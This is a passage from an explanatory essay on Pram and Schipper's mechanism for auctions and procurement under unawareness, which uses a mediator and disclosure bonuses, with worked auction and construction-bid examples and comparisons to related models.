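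Pram and Schipper start from an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid what they think the object is worth. In their example, the first bidder values it at 2. The second values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she knew about something the first bidder has thought of. He says nothing, wins at a price of 1 and gains 1. If he told her, she would win at a price of 2 and he would get nothing. His silence therefore gives the object to the person who would benefit less from it.

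Their solution adds a mediator and several stages. All participants first describe their costs or values in as much detail as they choose. The mediator combines the considerations in these reports into one list and announces it. Everyone must then extend their report to cover the full list, without contradicting what they said before. When nobody has anything to add, the mediator chooses the outcome with the highest total value. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), an extended abstract, states that truthful participants need at most three stages.

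The payment to each participant i has three parts:

payment to i = value of the outcome to the others + a term that does not depend on i's values + bonus.

The first two parts are a standard way of making people report their values honestly. For a single object, one version of them reproduces the second-price auction. The bonus rewards disclosure:

- If i alone was first to report everything on the final list, the bonus is m(i).
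- If another participant j was, i pays an equal share of j's bonus, which is m(j)/(n − 1) when there are n participants.
- Otherwise, the bonus is zero.

Here m(i) is the most i could have gained by keeping the list shorter, over all the reports people might have made. If i could not have gained anything, m(i) is zero.

Suppose the values in the auction example are the only possible ones. The first bidder could have gained 1 by keeping quiet, so his bonus is 1.

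| | First bidder | Second bidder | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps quiet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| He tells her, with no bonus | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| He tells her, with the bonus | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With the bonus, he no longer gains by keeping quiet. Pram and Schipper prove that reporting everything is always at least as good for a participant as any alternative, as far as that participant can foresee. The other participants fund the bonus, so the mediator needs no outside money.

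If two participants both know about the omitted consideration and report it at once, neither gets a bonus. Each still has a reason to report it, because a participant who keeps quiet while the other reports pays part of the other's bonus. An uninformed participant can therefore learn about the consideration more cheaply when several others already know.

### Who pays, and who would agree to take part

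In the example, the second bidder breaks even, but she can also lose. Suppose her initial value could have been 0 instead of 1. The first bidder might then have gained 2 by keeping quiet, so his bonus rises to 2. If her initial value was 1, she wins an object worth 3, pays 2 for it and another 2 towards the bonus, and ends up 1 worse off than if she had not taken part.

A naive bidder does not foresee this, so she willingly takes part in the mechanism and may regret it later. Pram and Schipper acknowledge that a bidder who suspects she has overlooked something may refuse to take part, for fear of having to pay for other people's disclosures.

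Pram and Schipper avoid part of this problem in procurement, where the buyer, not the competing sellers, pays the bonus. In 2024, American government agencies proposed banning reverse auctions, in which the lowest bid wins, for complex construction work. Critics often argue that such auctions stop buyers and contractors from sharing expertise. Pram and Schipper's mechanism is meant to combine this sharing with competition on price.

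In their example, one builder has costed items a and b of a project, and another has costed b and c. The example doesn't include the second builder's cost for item a, so we assume it is 10.

| Item | First builder | Second builder |
|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | 10, overlooked at first |
| b | 41 | 38 |
| c | 15, overlooked at first | 29 |
| Initial estimate | 64 | 67 |
| Full cost | 79 | 77 |

In an ordinary reverse auction, the first builder wins, although the second could do the work for less. If the buyer pays the second-lowest bid, the first builder receives 67 for work that costs it 79. With a mediator, both builders price all three items, so the second wins and receives 79. Neither gets a bonus, because neither listed all three items before the other.

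### What the designer has to know

The person who sets up the mechanism may also have overlooked something, so she cannot promise a particular outcome for every contingency. Pram and Schipper argue that she can instead commit to a general property, such as choosing the most valuable outcome given everyone's final reports. A court could check afterwards whether she had kept this promise. But the combined list still omits anything that no participant has thought of. If neither builder had considered item c, the second would price a and b at 48, win, and be paid the first builder's bid of 64, but the full job would cost 77.

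Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2023) concerns a decision-maker who relies on one expert to tell her about new actions. As Pram and Schipper describe it, the expert decides in each round whether to reveal something, and the decision-maker then proposes a new contract that he can accept or reject. The contract he ends up with must leave him at least as well off as if he had revealed less. Otherwise he would withhold any action that was good for her but bad for him.

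Herweg and Schmidt (2020) study a buyer and two contractors who may have noticed flaws in a project's design. As Pram and Schipper summarise the model, fixing a flaw has a known cost, the same for both contractors, and an industry expert can verify it. Pram and Schipper object that Herweg and Schmidt derive their equilibrium from a version of the model in which everyone has the same awareness, without checking what each contractor would expect as their awareness changed.

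### Irrelevant and invented possibilities

The industry expert matters in Herweg and Schmidt's model because the expert prevents contractors from earning a reward by inventing a flaw. Pram and Schipper avoid this problem by assuming that participants can leave out considerations they know about but cannot add false ones.

Real contractors face no such limit. Pram and Schipper give the example of a builder who says that digging near a railway station may or may not uncover an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The statement cannot be false, because it rules nothing out. It therefore carries no information in the usual sense, but it can make the buyer aware of a serious risk. A builder who wanted a bonus could say the same about buried treasure or rare newts, and nobody could prove that he had lied.

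Pram and Schipper intend the bonus to reflect how much a disclosure could affect total welfare, which should discourage trivial disclosures. But their formula compares every possible earlier report with every possible later one, even if the two could not come from the same person. Suppose the second bidder's value is either 0 or 1 and a new consideration changes neither figure. The first bidder values the object at 2. He gains 2 if her value is 0 and 1 if it is 1. The bonus is the difference, so he receives 1 for telling her something irrelevant. A designer could pay only for considerations that change someone's final report, but participants might then pretend to have changed their minds.

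Rewards also work poorly when disclosure creates no extra value. In the auction, telling the second bidder raises the total gain from 2 to 3, and the extra 1 can fund a reward. When the ticket seller tells the buyer about C, he only prevents a transfer from her to him. He gains 25 on average by selling her a ticket worth 20 for 45, so she would have to pay him at least 25 to disclose, and would lose at least as much as she would without the information. She would lose less if someone with no ticket to sell told her about C, or if the seller had a legal duty to disclose it and a court could later establish that he had known.
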